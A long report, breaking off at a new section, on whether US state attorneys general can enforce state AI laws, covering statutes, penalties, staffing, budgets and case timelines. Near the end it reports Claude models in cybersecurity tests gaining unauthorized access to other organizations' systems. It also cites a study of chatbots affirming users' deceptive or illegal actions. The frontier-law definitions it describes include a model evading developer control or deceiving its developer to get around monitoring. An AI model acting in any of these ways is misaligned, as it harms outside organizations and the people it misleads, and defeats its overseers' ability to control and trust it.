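# Can US state attorneys general enforce a growing body of AI laws?

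## Who enforces state AI laws and what the laws require

State legislatures have written most of the American law that deals specifically with artificial intelligence, and they have left most of its enforcement to state attorneys general. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, and voters in 43 states elect theirs. The office defends the state in court, advises its agencies and handles some criminal work. It also investigates and sues companies on behalf of the state's people, usually through a consumer-protection division that routinely handles cases involving debt collectors, robocalls and car dealers. In a few states, a separate consumer or privacy agency does some of this work.

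States have passed AI laws quickly. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted around 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted or enacted in 2025, including resolutions and study committees as well as laws that bind companies. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), counted more than a dozen new AI laws in California alone by October 2025. States added more in their 2026 sessions, when Colorado rewrote its main AI act before the original had taken effect and Illinois passed a law on the most advanced models.

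### From complaint to penalty

An attorney general's case usually starts with a customer's complaint, a news story, a researcher's findings or a tip from an employee. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Releases Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) directs people who believe unlawful use of AI has harmed them to an online complaint form. Complaints work well for injuries that people notice, such as a refused apartment or a disturbing conversation with a chatbot, but are much less likely to reveal that a company skipped a safety test.

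Staff lawyers then decide whether to investigate. Their main tool is the investigative subpoena, a formal demand for documents or testimony that an attorney general can issue before suing. Some states call it a civil investigative demand. Connecticut's powers are fairly typical. Its unfair-trade law lets the state demand records, compel testimony and enter business premises, according to Mondaq's *Old Laws, New Tricks*. A company can ask a judge to narrow the demand, though its lawyers will often negotiate over deadlines and trade secrets first. From an AI company, the office may want test results, chat logs, records of training data and internal messages. To interpret this material, the office needs a technologist, a technical expert who examines systems, data and code for the lawyers. An office without one can hire an outside expert.

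The two sides then negotiate, and many cases settle. The company agrees to pay and to change its conduct, often without admitting fault. The two sides may file the settlement with a court, so that a later breach also violates a court order. If talks fail, the attorney general sues and must show that the company more likely than not broke the law. A judge can then impose a civil penalty, order refunds for people who lost money, and issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. For a rich company, the injunction may matter more than the penalty because it can govern how a product works for years.

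Some AI laws add a cure period to this sequence. Before January 1, 2030, Colorado's attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to fix an alleged violation before bringing any action, according to *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the state's current act. A company that fixes the problem in that time may avoid a suit.

Attorneys general also have wide discretion over which cases to bring. Colorado's Department of Law told businesses in October 2026 that enforcement of its new AI rules would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies come into compliance. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a promise binds nobody and leaves the key phrase undefined. For the public,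 this discretion matters most where a law has no private right of action, which would let injured people sue under it themselves, because a violation then goes unpunished if the attorney general doesn't bring a case.

### Consumer-protection statutes

State attorneys general could sue AI companies before any legislature had passed a law about AI, because every state has a general statute against unfair or deceptive business practices. Roughly, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. Under the federal test, which many states use, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers could not reasonably avoid and that wider benefits do not outweigh. Neither test depends on the technology, so a false claim about a product is still deceptive if a language model generated it.

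Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, issued a memorandum on February 25, 2026 explaining how the laws his office already enforced applied to AI. These laws covered civil rights, privacy and data security, antitrust and unfair trade practices. Tong listed business uses of AI that included screening tenants, making hiring and loan decisions, handling insurance claims and targeting advertisements. One possible violation described in the memorandum, using an AI system to advertise a product in a way that misrepresents its price or quality, relies on a legal theory that consumer lawyers would have recognized decades ago.

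Privacy World's *Old Laws, New Tricks* (2026) notes that Connecticut had no statewide AI law at the time. The law firm Buchalter, in *States Do Not Need an AI Law to Enforce AI* (2026), took the memorandum as a reminder that a state can bring a case without one. Connecticut has since passed an AI law. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the law's obligations began to apply on October 1, 2026, and include a requirement that employers disclose in layoff notices whether AI played a part.

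States have two reasons to pass AI-specific laws even though older statutes reach far. First, violations can be easier to prove. Under a general statute, the attorney general's office has to argue that a practice misled people or hurt them unfairly, and a company can contest every step. Under a law that requires a chatbot to identify itself as a machine, a missing notice is a violation even if nobody was fooled. Second, consumer-protection statutes deal with what a company has said, sold or done, and generally don't require it to write a safety plan or report a laboratory incident to the state within three days.

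### Present-harm laws and frontier laws

That gap separates two groups of AI law. Present-harm laws deal with injuries that are already happening, such as those from biased hiring tools, chatbots that harm children, and deepfakes. Frontier laws place safety, disclosure or reporting duties on the developers of the most advanced models because those models might one day cause harm on a much larger scale. When California's frontier law passed, the law firm ZwillGen (2025) similarly separated bills on frontier models from those on companion chatbots, mental-health treatment and automated decisions.

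Three states have comprehensive frontier laws. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. New York has the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* largely rewrote in 2026. The third is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (usually called SB 315), which the governor signed on July 6, 2026.

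Present-harm laws are more numerous and more varied. Colorado's current act, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that materially influence "consequential decisions" about consumers. It takes effect in January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, House Bill 149, prohibits building or deploying AI with certain intents, including to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. California and New York both regulate companion chatbots, programs designed to keep up something like a personal relationship with the user. Utah requires some businesses to tell customers that they are dealing with AI.

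| Law | Subject | In force | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Cure period | Private right of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier models | Jan 1, 2026 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | None | None for the safety duties; employees can sue over retaliation |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier models | Jan 1, 2027 | Attorney general; a state office polices filings | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | None | None |
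| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier models | Jan 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Attorney general; the emergency agency polices filings | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | None | None |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated decisions | Jan 1, 2027 | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation | 60 days, for actions before 2030 | None |
| Texas HB 149 | Intentional harmful uses of AI | Jan 1, 2026 | Attorney general | $200,000 per incurable violation; $40,000 a day if it continues | 60 days | None |
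| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Jan 1, 2026 | Injured users | No state penalty; actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | None | Yes |
| New York companion law | Companion chatbots | Nov 5, 2025 | Attorney general | $15,000 a day | None | None |
| Utah AI Policy Act | Disclosure of AI use | May 1, 2024 | Division of Consumer Protection | $2,500 per violation; $5,000 for breaching an order | None | None |

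Six of the eight laws rely on an attorney general to enforce their main penalties. Only California's chatbot law, SB 243, lets injured users sue under the act itself.

The penalty column can mislead because the laws count violations differently. Colorado's attorney general has exclusive authority to enforce SB 26-189 and can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The act is enforced through the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which counts a separate violation for each consumer or transaction. A lender that failed to give 1,000 rejected applicants the required notice could therefore, in theory, face up to $20 million. A frontier developer that failed to report one incident under California's SB 53 would face at most $1 million. SB 53's heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual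 revenue, so the maximum penalty for a single violation is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest of them.

Those maximums used to be higher. SB 53 had a $10 million maximum until late in the legislative process, according to *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for the bill's last hearing from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million when it brought RAISE closer to the California law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

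### What counts as a catastrophic risk

All three frontier laws use essentially the same definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 computing operations. Whoever trains one is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

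A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The damage has to come from a single incident, and in that incident the model has to be doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
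- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The statutes exclude information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere, lawful federal activities, and a fall in a company's share price.

The definition covers only harm from a "single incident." If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over two years, one user at a time, it would not meet the definition, because no one event harmed more than 50 people. The deaths might lead to lawsuits in a dozen states, but those cases would fall under the present-harm laws and the consumer-protection statutes.

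### What frontier developers have to do

The central document under SB 53 is the frontier AI framework, which a large frontier developer must write, publish on its website and follow. It must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

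In both California and New York, the company chooses what its framework says and then becomes liable for departing from it, so neither state sets a safety standard. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the state's bill simply has developers explain whether and how they manage these risks. New York requires a little more. Its framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while California's must describe how the company "approaches" them. A cautious company that promises a lot can therefore commit more violations than one that promises little.

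Developers must issue a transparency report no later than the release of each new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers must list the release date, languages, intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact them. Large ones must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card, the technical document that leading companies already publish with a new model, meets the requirement if it contains these items. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

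The duty with a clock on it is incident reporting. A critical safety incident is any of four things:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights that leads to death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

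Only the last of these can occur before anyone is hurt or anything is destroyed. Under these definitions, the theft of a company's most powerful model would not require a report if the thief had not yet harmed anyone with it. California's legislators narrowed the definitions late in the process to cover mostly events that result in harm.

In California, the developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, so a company can't extend the deadline by delaying its determination. Illinois also allows 72 hours from reasonable belief. In all three states, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk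 of death or serious injury.

The attorneys general of California and New York can sue over a late report, but developers don't send the reports to them. California developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, which may pass the reports on to other agencies. New York developers report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must consider forwarding the reports to the attorney general. Illinois developers report to both the state emergency agency and the attorney general.

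Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, including unreleased ones, every three months by default. In California, a developer can set a different reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, while in New York the office must agree to the change. The summaries are confidential, and the public cannot obtain them or the incident reports through public-records requests.

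All three statutes prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that a company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This prohibition is the part of a frontier law that looks most like ordinary consumer protection.

The states differ most on whistleblower protection. California's SB 53 bars a frontier developer from retaliating against a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department is not covered, though California's general whistleblower law still applies. Late amendments removed contractors from the bill's protection. An employee who sues must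 show that the report was a contributing factor in the retaliation. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. Illinois copied most of these provisions, but New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

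Illinois is the only state that requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out. Starting in 2028, each developer must hire an auditor to check whether it has followed its own framework and the act's requirements on frameworks and disclosure. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the attorney general receives a redacted copy of the report. An early version of California's SB 53 required audits starting in 2030, but the legislature dropped them.

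New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contact people before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. An agency can fine a company $1,000 a day for not filing. Both states also charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the law. California has no equivalent rules.

### Who can go to court

California is unusually strict about who can enforce SB 53. The law allows penalties only through "a civil action brought only by the Attorney General." District attorneys and some city attorneys can bring consumer cases under the state's unfair-competition law, but they cannot collect SB 53 penalties. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports but cannot fine anyone over them. The act gives the attorney general no right to inspect a laboratory and no auditor's report to start from,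 so an investigation would have to rely on the office's general powers, chiefly the investigative subpoena, and on what employees choose to disclose.

The penalty clauses in all three states are also limited to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report a critical safety incident, but if it fails to do so, the attorney general cannot seek a civil penalty under these acts.

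State attorneys general are also taking on more AI work outside the frontier laws. Colorado's automated-decision act and a separate chatbot safety act both take effect on January 1, 2027, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) covers the rules for both. New York's attorney general already enforces the companion-chatbot law and will begin enforcing RAISE the same day. California's attorney general has been responsible for enforcing SB 53 for nearly a year, and also handles any consumer complaints about AI products that the office chooses to pursue. The same office that might sue over a chatbot's conversations with a teenager would also have to notice and prove that a developer broke its own safety framework, and it is unclear whether one small group of enforcers can do both.

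## How many people, how much money and how long a case takes

Whether state attorneys general can enforce AI laws depends partly on their enforcement capacity, meaning the lawyers, investigators, technical staff, money, legal powers and time they can devote to detecting and proving violations. California's figures are unusually detailed because the governor asks the legislature for new staff separately for each law and gives the cost of each request.

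### California's attorney general

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, runs the state's Department of Justice. The governor's 2026–27 budget proposed $1.3 billion and 6,093 positions for the department, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026). Most of those positions have nothing to do with technology companies, since the department also keeps criminal records, regulates firearms and defends state agencies in court. Cases against AI companies fall mainly to its Division of Public Rights, where consumer protection is one of twelve sections. The committee's overview doesn't include a headcount for that section.

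The requests for individual laws are more useful. The table lists the new positions the governor proposed for 2026–27 to enforce AI laws and one closely related social media law.

| Law | Enforcer | New positions | First-year cost | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, frontier models | Department of Justice | 8 | $2.2 million | General Fund |
| SB 53, incident reports and risk summaries | Office of Emergency Services | 2 | $618,000 | General Fund |
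| AB 853, labels and origin data for AI-made content | Department of Justice | 4 | $1.2 million | Unfair Competition Law Fund |
| AB 56, warning labels on social media | Department of Justice | 2 | $595,000 | Unfair Competition Law Fund |
| AB 2355, AI disclaimers on campaign advertisements | Fair Political Practices Commission | 1.5 | $360,000 | General Fund |

That comes to 17.5 positions and about $5 million. The Assembly Budget Committee's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* approved the requests from the Department of Justice and the Office of Emergency Services without changes.

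The eight people assigned to SB 53 would review whistleblower complaints, write an annual report to the legislature, investigate developers and sue them. The department told lawmakers that it would also need outside consultants with deep technical expertise, which it expected to cost $250,000, according to the Assembly Budget Committee (2026). For the social-media law, the department expected computer science experts to charge $500 to $1,000 an hour, or more. At those rates, $250,000 would buy 250 to 500 hours, or roughly six to twelve weeks of one expert working full time.

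In its funding request for AB 853, the department said it lacked the lawyers and technical resources to evaluate AI disclosures, detect violations and investigate deceptive practices at the scale the law requires. An office asking for money has a reason to emphasize what it lacks, but the department still acknowledged that its existing staff could not absorb the work.

An earlier estimate suggests how much staff and money the department would have liked. In 2025 the legislature considered SB 69, which would have required the department to build a permanent program of AI expertise, with a designated team and specialized legal and technical staff. The department said the program would cost $7 million a year for 28 positions plus outside consultants, and that it could not carry out the bill without new money, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69* (2025). The bill was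 stopped for that year when a committee held it on August 29, 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 69* (2025).

Bonta went ahead with some kind of program, telling Reuters in a February 2026 interview carried by The Standard that his office was "beefing up" its in-house expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program." At the time, the office was investigating Elon Musk's company xAI over sexualized images made by its chatbot, Grok. The published interview includes no staff number or budget for the program. The SB 53 and AB 853 requests total 12 positions, fewer than half of the 28 in the earlier estimate, although the 28 also included staff for criminal law, administration and the department's general counsel.

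The funding for some of these jobs is also not very secure. It comes from the Unfair Competition Law Fund, which holds penalties from earlier consumer cases and pays for new ones. The state borrowed $130 million from the fund in 2024–25 and $150 million in 2025–26 to support the general budget. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review reported a projected balance of $1.9 million in 2026–27, down from $216 million two years earlier. The loans have no mandatory repayment date, though the state has scheduled repayment for around 2027–28. The committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2025) reports that the department had already lost 137 vacant positions in a statewide savings drive.

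Other litigation takes up far more of the department's time than AI does. The Assembly Budget Committee reported that the department spent 92,212 hours and about $20.4 million on work connected with the current federal administration in the year to June 2025. If a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year, that is the work of about 51 people, more than six times the proposed SB 53 team. The division that would sue an AI company does some of this work.

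### California's privacy agency

California also has a privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, known as CalPrivacy. It enforces the Delete Act, which regulates data brokers, and shares enforcement of the state's consumer privacy law with the attorney general. Its rules cover some automated decisions.

The agency's budget rose from $16.6 million in 2025–26 to $19.7 million in 2026–27, with authority for nine new positions, according to *Administrative & Budget Update* by its deputy director of administration, Chitambira (2026). In February, Chitambira counted 53 authorized positions, so the agency should reach about 62 once it fills the new ones. Only some of these people work on enforcement; others write rules, run public outreach or handle administration.

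Consumers have sent the agency far more complaints than it can investigate. It received 12,546 between July 2023 and March 2026, according to *Enforcement Update* by its enforcement chief, Macko (2026). When the agency asked for five more attorneys and an analyst, it said that each enforcement attorney had about 58 privacy cases and that thousands of cases were waiting for investigation. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review reported that attorneys were spending about a quarter of their time on the initial review of complaints because nobody else was available to do it.

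Macko counted a dozen enforcement actions under the consumer privacy law since 2022, by CalPrivacy and the attorney general together, and about a dozen more by CalPrivacy under the Delete Act. Comparing these two dozen actions with the 12,546 complaints overstates the shortfall in enforcement, since several complaints may concern one company and some will be mistaken. The count also excludes open investigations. Hudson Cook's *California Privacy Protection Agency Heralds a New Era of Privacy Enforcement* (2025) reported that CalPrivacy had hundreds of these in September 2025, many still unknown to the businesses concerned.

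CalPrivacy also has technologists on its enforcement staff. Macko listed "research technologists" as one of the team's three groups, alongside attorneys and legal support staff, but did not say how many people each has. The attorney general's requests rely more on consultants. Consultants can be better specialists than anyone the state could hire, but they arrive once a case exists, while an employee can look for violations before anyone has complained.

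### What other states disclose

Comparable figures for other states are hard to find. There seems to be no current public headcount of the lawyers, investigators and technologists who handle AI and privacy cases in Texas, Colorado, Connecticut or Oregon, or in a small state such as New Hampshire. Fiscal notes, the cost estimates that legislative staff attach to bills, sometimes include the positions a law is expected to require, but they don't show whether the attorney general later filled those positions or what other work the people hired do.

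Some offices have announced teams without saying how large they are. Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, set up a privacy team within the consumer protection division in June 2024 and expected it to become the largest of its kind in the country. New Hampshire created a data privacy unit the same year. Fox-Sowell (2026) reported in *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* that New York's new AI unit, ASSET, will lead enforcement of the state's RAISE Act.

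Fox-Sowell also cited a November 2026 report from the National Association of State Chief Information Officers, in which 75 percent of respondents called insufficient staffing a major challenge and 56 percent had no dedicated AI budget. Those figures cover how states govern AI inside their own agencies, so they don't show how many people a state has available to investigate a company.

### Sharing the work

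Attorneys general make up for small staffs by working together. In a multistate investigation, a few offices usually do most of the work of reading documents, questioning witnesses and negotiating, while others contribute staff or money, or just join the settlement. This lets a state with two privacy lawyers take part in a case it could not bring alone. It also puts pressure on the company, which would otherwise have to settle with each state separately.

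Joint state action on technology has grown quickly. The law firm Troutman, which tracks state enforcement for its corporate clients, counted three technology actions involving at least five states in 2020 and 31 in 2025 (*Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report*, 2026). The three largest coalitions in its records, with 57, 42 and 36 states and territories, all dealt with AI and dated from the first four months of 2026. But a large coalition doesn't necessarily mean a large investigation. The 42-member group wrote a letter to Congress supporting chatbot safety measures, which takes far less work than a lawsuit.

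Several standing groups support this cooperation. One is the Consortium of Privacy Regulators, which CalPrivacy and seven attorneys general, including those of California, Colorado, Connecticut and Oregon, formed in April 2025 to share expertise and coordinate investigations. That September, CalPrivacy and the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut jointly contacted businesses that appeared to be ignoring customers' requests to opt out of the sale of their data. Because many state privacy laws have similar opt-out rules, one technical test could provide evidence for several offices.

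The Attorney General Alliance, another association of attorneys general, has an AI task force that the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah launched in November 2025 with OpenAI and Microsoft. The companies know more about their systems than any state office does, so they could help states learn how the technology works. Their help is less useful when a state investigates one of them, because the state then needs an expert who doesn't work for that company.

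The National Association of Attorneys General trains staff in attorneys general's offices and publishes a regular briefing for them on emerging technology. The August 2026 issue covered AI's effects on legal work and a Stanford study of 11 chatbots, which found that they affirmed users' actions much more often than people did, including when those actions were deceptive or illegal. A consumer lawyer could get a good idea for a case from reading this, but would need much more than a newsletter to learn how to check a developer's test results.

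States can also hire private law firms and pay them a share of what they recover. The firm bears much of the cost and risk, so the state doesn't need millions of dollars before it sues. Texas used outside firms in its facial recognition case against Meta, which ended in a $1.4 billion settlement. This arrangement would work badly for a frontier AI law with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. At an assumed but plausible share of 20 percent, a firm would earn at most $200,000 from a case over a single violation.

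### What Troutman's count includes

Troutman recorded 307 state enforcement activities in privacy, cybersecurity and AI from 2020 through April 2026. Thirty-six of these (11.7 percent) concerned AI. The annual total for all three subjects rose from 31 in 2022 to 65 in 2024 and 99 in 2025, with 43 more in the first four months of 2026.

Troutman's count of "activities" includes lawsuits, settlements, investigative subpoenas, sweeps of whole industries and published statements of enforcement priorities. A guidance document and a three-year lawsuit each add one to the total.

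Troutman counted 12 AI activities from January through April 2026 and described AI as the fastest-growing category. Seven were guidance, advisories or announcements of enforcement frameworks, one was the letter to Congress, and four were other kinds of activity. Most of the activity also has little to do with frontier safety. Troutman labeled 13 of its 36 AI entries as unfair or deceptive practices, 11 as fraud, scams or manipulation, and only three as AI safety or model safety. Some entries received more than one label.

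The number of activities each state led gives a rough idea of how busy its attorney general's office is, though it doesn't measure staff. California led 32, New York 26, North Carolina 24 and Texas 19. Connecticut, Oregon and West Virginia each led 11. Colorado was not in the top ten, although it has one of the best-known AI laws in the country.

Any public count will miss some investigations, because they often stay confidential until they end. Troutman, a law firm, also has a commercial reason to describe state enforcement as a growing threat, because it sells advice to companies that worry about it. Its broad definition supports that description. The count is still useful because Troutman publishes its definition and separates the types of activity, but the headline number shouldn't be read as a number of cases.

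Troutman found that 63 of 259 investigations and actions, about 24 percent, had led to monetary settlements, and concluded that most cases close without a payment. But its records don't include closing dates, so some of the other 196 may still be open.

### From opening to settlement

Troutman can't calculate how long a typical case takes because it doesn't have closing dates. Individual cases give some idea, and the fast ones tend to involve violations that an investigator can see from outside the company.

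California's case against the cosmetics retailer Sephora is the earliest of the privacy actions that Macko counted. In June 2021, the attorney general's office began checking whether large retailers honored Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that tells websites not to sell a visitor's personal information. The office notified Sephora of alleged violations, and the law at the time gave the company 30 days to fix them. The office said Sephora failed to do so. On August 24, 2022, Bonta announced a settlement in which the company agreed to pay $1.2 million, honor the browser setting and report to the state on its compliance.

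The whole process took about 14 months. Investigators needed little from inside the company to establish the basic facts, because they could turn on the setting, visit the website and record where the data went. Most violations of a frontier AI law would be harder to observe.

Contested cases take longer. Texas sued Meta in February 2022 and settled in July 2024, more than 29 months later, not counting the investigation before the suit. California's Department of Justice plans a new team to pursue illegal online gambling. It told lawmakers that two attorneys and a legal secretary would handle one or two cases at a time and that each would take around three years, the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review reported. The team also expects to need software consultants and expert witnesses. This is an official estimate of the time and staff needed to sue online companies, although it covers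 gambling cases rather than AI cases.

### A unit of ten lawyers

The gambling estimate makes it possible to work out roughly what a small technology unit could do. Suppose a state has ten lawyers for AI cases. The following figures are assumptions, some better grounded than others:

- Each lawyer works 1,800 hours a year and spends a quarter of them reviewing complaints, as CalPrivacy's attorneys did. That leaves 13,500 hours for cases.
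- A contested lawsuit lasts three years. Two lawyers working full time for three years put in 10,800 hours, so a lawsuit takes 5,400 hours if they can handle two at once and 10,800 if they can handle only one.
- A case that settles before a lawsuit takes 600 hours. This is a guess, with no official figure behind it.
- The legislature has assigned the unit 12 AI laws. Latham & Watkins counted more than that in California by October 2025, though the attorney general does not enforce all of them.

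| | Lighter lawsuits | Heavier lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per lawsuit | 5,400 | 10,800 |
| Lawsuits open at once (chosen for the example) | 4 | 3 |
| Hours a year spent on lawsuits | 7,200 | 10,800 |
| Hours left for other cases | 6,300 | 2,700 |
| Settlements without a lawsuit, per year | About 10 | 4 or 5 |
| Lawsuits finished per year | 1.3 | 1 |
| Average wait between finished lawsuits under any one law | 9 years | 12 years |

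In the lighter version, the unit finishes about one case per law each year, and nearly all are settlements. In the heavier version, it finishes fewer than six cases a year in total, so about half the laws have no completed case in a given year even if the unit spreads its work evenly. It probably wouldn't, because a unit that receives hundreds of complaints about chatbots and none about safety frameworks has good reasons to spend its time on chatbots.

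If a settlement takes 300 hours instead of the guessed 600, the number of settlements doubles, and if it takes 1,200, the number halves. The number of lawsuits doesn't change, because it depends on the three-year estimate and the number of lawyers per case. Sharing lawsuits among states would help more. If four states split one evenly, each would need only 1,350 to 2,700 hours, plus coordination time.

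AI may also reduce the hours of work, particularly for sorting through millions of internal messages. The National Association of Attorneys General pointed readers to a small law firm that uses Anthropic's Claude to compete with much larger ones, and suggested that attorneys general's offices might learn from the firm's methods. Defendants have the same tools and more money to spend on them, so the state may review documents faster without finishing its lawsuits sooner.

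The cost of a lawsuit is easier to estimate. California's spending on federal litigation works out to about $221 an hour. At that rate, each lawsuit in the example would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million. The median monetary settlement in Troutman's records was $530,000, excluding the 12 largest, which were each at least $40 million. An attorney general may still bring a case that loses money to win an injunction, but an office that depends on penalties to pay its staff can't bring many such cases.

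Eight people may well be enough to handle the lawsuits under a frontier law, because it covers so few companies. CalPrivacy's attorneys had 58 cases each, while SB 53's heaviest duties probably apply to fewer than a dozen developers. If all eight people on California's proposed SB 53 team were lawyers who only litigated, then going by the gambling estimate, they could run four to eight lawsuits at once, perhaps enough to sue most of the large developers in the same year. It is harder for so small a team to find out that a developer has done something wrong, and its consulting budget pays for one expert for about three months at most.

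## The case that frontier duties will go unmonitored

Some critics of the frontier laws, including the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, expect developers to break the laws without anyone finding out. Gallagher complained in the group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*: "The laws created accountability on paper, but no mechanism to check it." Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, has accused individual companies of not following their own safety plans.

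Legal scholars and legislators have shared this worry. Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academics, including the former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, for advice on regulating advanced AI. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), set out principles of "trust but verify," including independent checks on companies' safety claims. State senator Scott Wiener put independent audits into an early version of SB 53, which he wrote, and Illinois lawmakers later included them in the bill they enacted.

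The combined argument is that attorneys general find cases largely through complaints, and a catastrophe has no victims to complain until it happens. The frontier laws rely on what developers report about themselves, so someone has to check the reports, which takes rare expertise and access to unpublished material. Legislatures also keep giving the same offices more AI laws to enforce. Most of the critics write about audits and standards, so the budget figures are better evidence on state staffing.

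### Complaints and visible victims

If a developer runs only half the biological-weapons tests its framework promises, probably nobody outside the company will notice, including the people the tests protect, so a complaint is unlikely.

Handling complaints also takes time that an office could spend looking for other violations. CalPrivacy's attorneys spent about a quarter of their hours on the initial review of complaints and still had thousands waiting. Elections may also lead attorneys general to favor complaints, because they can name the people who received refunds but can't prove that an accident would have happened without their work. Only three of the 36 AI activities Troutman counted concerned AI safety or model safety, which fits this account, though most of the 36 predate the frontier laws.

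*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes advocates of frontier regulation as admitting that the harms have not occurred yet and there are no victims, while arguing that governments need monitoring now to spot the harms when they emerge. A similar problem arises with less dramatic harms when they are thinly spread. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a study of how states govern their own AI systems, observes that diffuse harms rarely produce organized parties.

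Attorneys general don't always wait for complaints, however. California found Sephora's violations by checking retailers' websites itself. It could check compliance with part of SB 53 the same way. One employee could confirm in an afternoon that each large developer has published a framework and a transparency report, but couldn't tell from the website whether the developer had followed its framework.

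### Relying on the developer's account

The state depends on developers to tell it about most of what happens inside their laboratories. Even the number of incident reports is not yet public. The California Office of Emergency Services is due to give the legislature its first annual report on critical safety incidents on January 1, 2027, a year after SB 53 took effect.

A lapse at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows what outsiders can miss. The company uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on about 133 million conversations between its models and contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public knows about this because Anthropic disclosed it in August 2026. Whether or not the lapse broke any law, it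 continued for more than three months after SB 53 took effect, and nobody could have detected it by reading the company's website.

Developers can also be wrong about their own systems. In July 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts. The company noticed them in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and found a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious.

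So even an honest company can produce an incomplete report. To check Anthropic's first count, a state investigator would have needed to know that the missing transcripts existed, and Anthropic itself didn't know that.

### What expert scrutiny involves

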